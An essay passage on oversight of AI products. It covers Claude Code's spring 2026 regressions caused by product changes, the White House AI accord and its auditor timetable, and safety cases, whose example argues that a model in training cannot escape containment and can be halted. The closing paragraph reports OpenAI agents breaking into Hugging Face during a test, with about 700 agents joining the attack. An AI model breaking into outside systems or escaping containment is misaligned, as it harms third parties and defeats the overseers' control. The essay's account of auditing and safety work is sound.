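A fixed model name doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour either. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

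| Date | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The default amount of reasoning went from high to medium, to reduce delays | Reversed on 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug made the product keep deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an idle hour | Fixed on 10 April |
| 16 April | A new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its texts short | Reversed on 20 April |

The company had announced the first change in the product, and users could undo it, but most kept the default. Nobody could see the second. The third had passed several weeks of testing. Only after the complaints did one test in a broader set show a 3% drop in performance. Developers who called the same models directly had none of these problems.

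Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to introduce riskier changes gradually. It had promised more sensitive tests after the faults of 2025, but seven months later its tests missed these changes too. The earlier faults were in the servers and the later ones in the product, but in both cases complaints came before the company's tests showed anything wrong. Under DO-330 or ISO 26262, a team that had qualified Claude Code in February would have had to assess it again after each change, even though the model was still Opus 4.6.

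### Outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of supervision. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor independently assesses the controls, and a board committee receives all the reports.

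The accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| By | What each company should have |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A team of its own watching over model safety, an outside auditor, and a public timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards of its own for those controls and, if possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

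In early December 2026 these were still promises. Together, the companies had only signed a two-page document and agreed on a timetable. They have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The commitment on the board committee is weaker still, because each company only "will aim to" have it meet, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

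The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. None of the five commitments includes publishing the auditors' findings, and the companies will write the minimum standards themselves.

The audits concern dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that break into computer systems, so they will also have little to do with whether an assistant's answers are right. An auditor could approve every control at a company whose assistant regularly leaves the deposit out of car loan calculations.

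Auditors also need something to examine, and a language model developer could give them a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades.

A company's safety case starts with a claim, such as that a model in training can't attack outside computers. The company divides this into smaller claims that it can support separately. One might be that the model has no live internet access, and another that staff could stop it quickly if it found a way out. For the first, the company could present the results of deliberate attempts to break the containment. For the second, it could show how long a halt order takes to work in drills. A reviewer then looks for gaps, for instance by asking whether the halt is quick enough or whether anyone would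 notice the escape.

A safety case suits language models better than a fixed pass mark, because its argument can fit a particular use and include different kinds of evidence. Its weakness is that the people who write it usually want its conclusion to be true. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found the safety case full of errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long.

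An outside reviewer is a partial remedy if the company provides enough access. METR did some work of this kind before the accord. It investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR was investigating an accident that had already happened, but the accord's auditors are supposed to find weak controls before one does.
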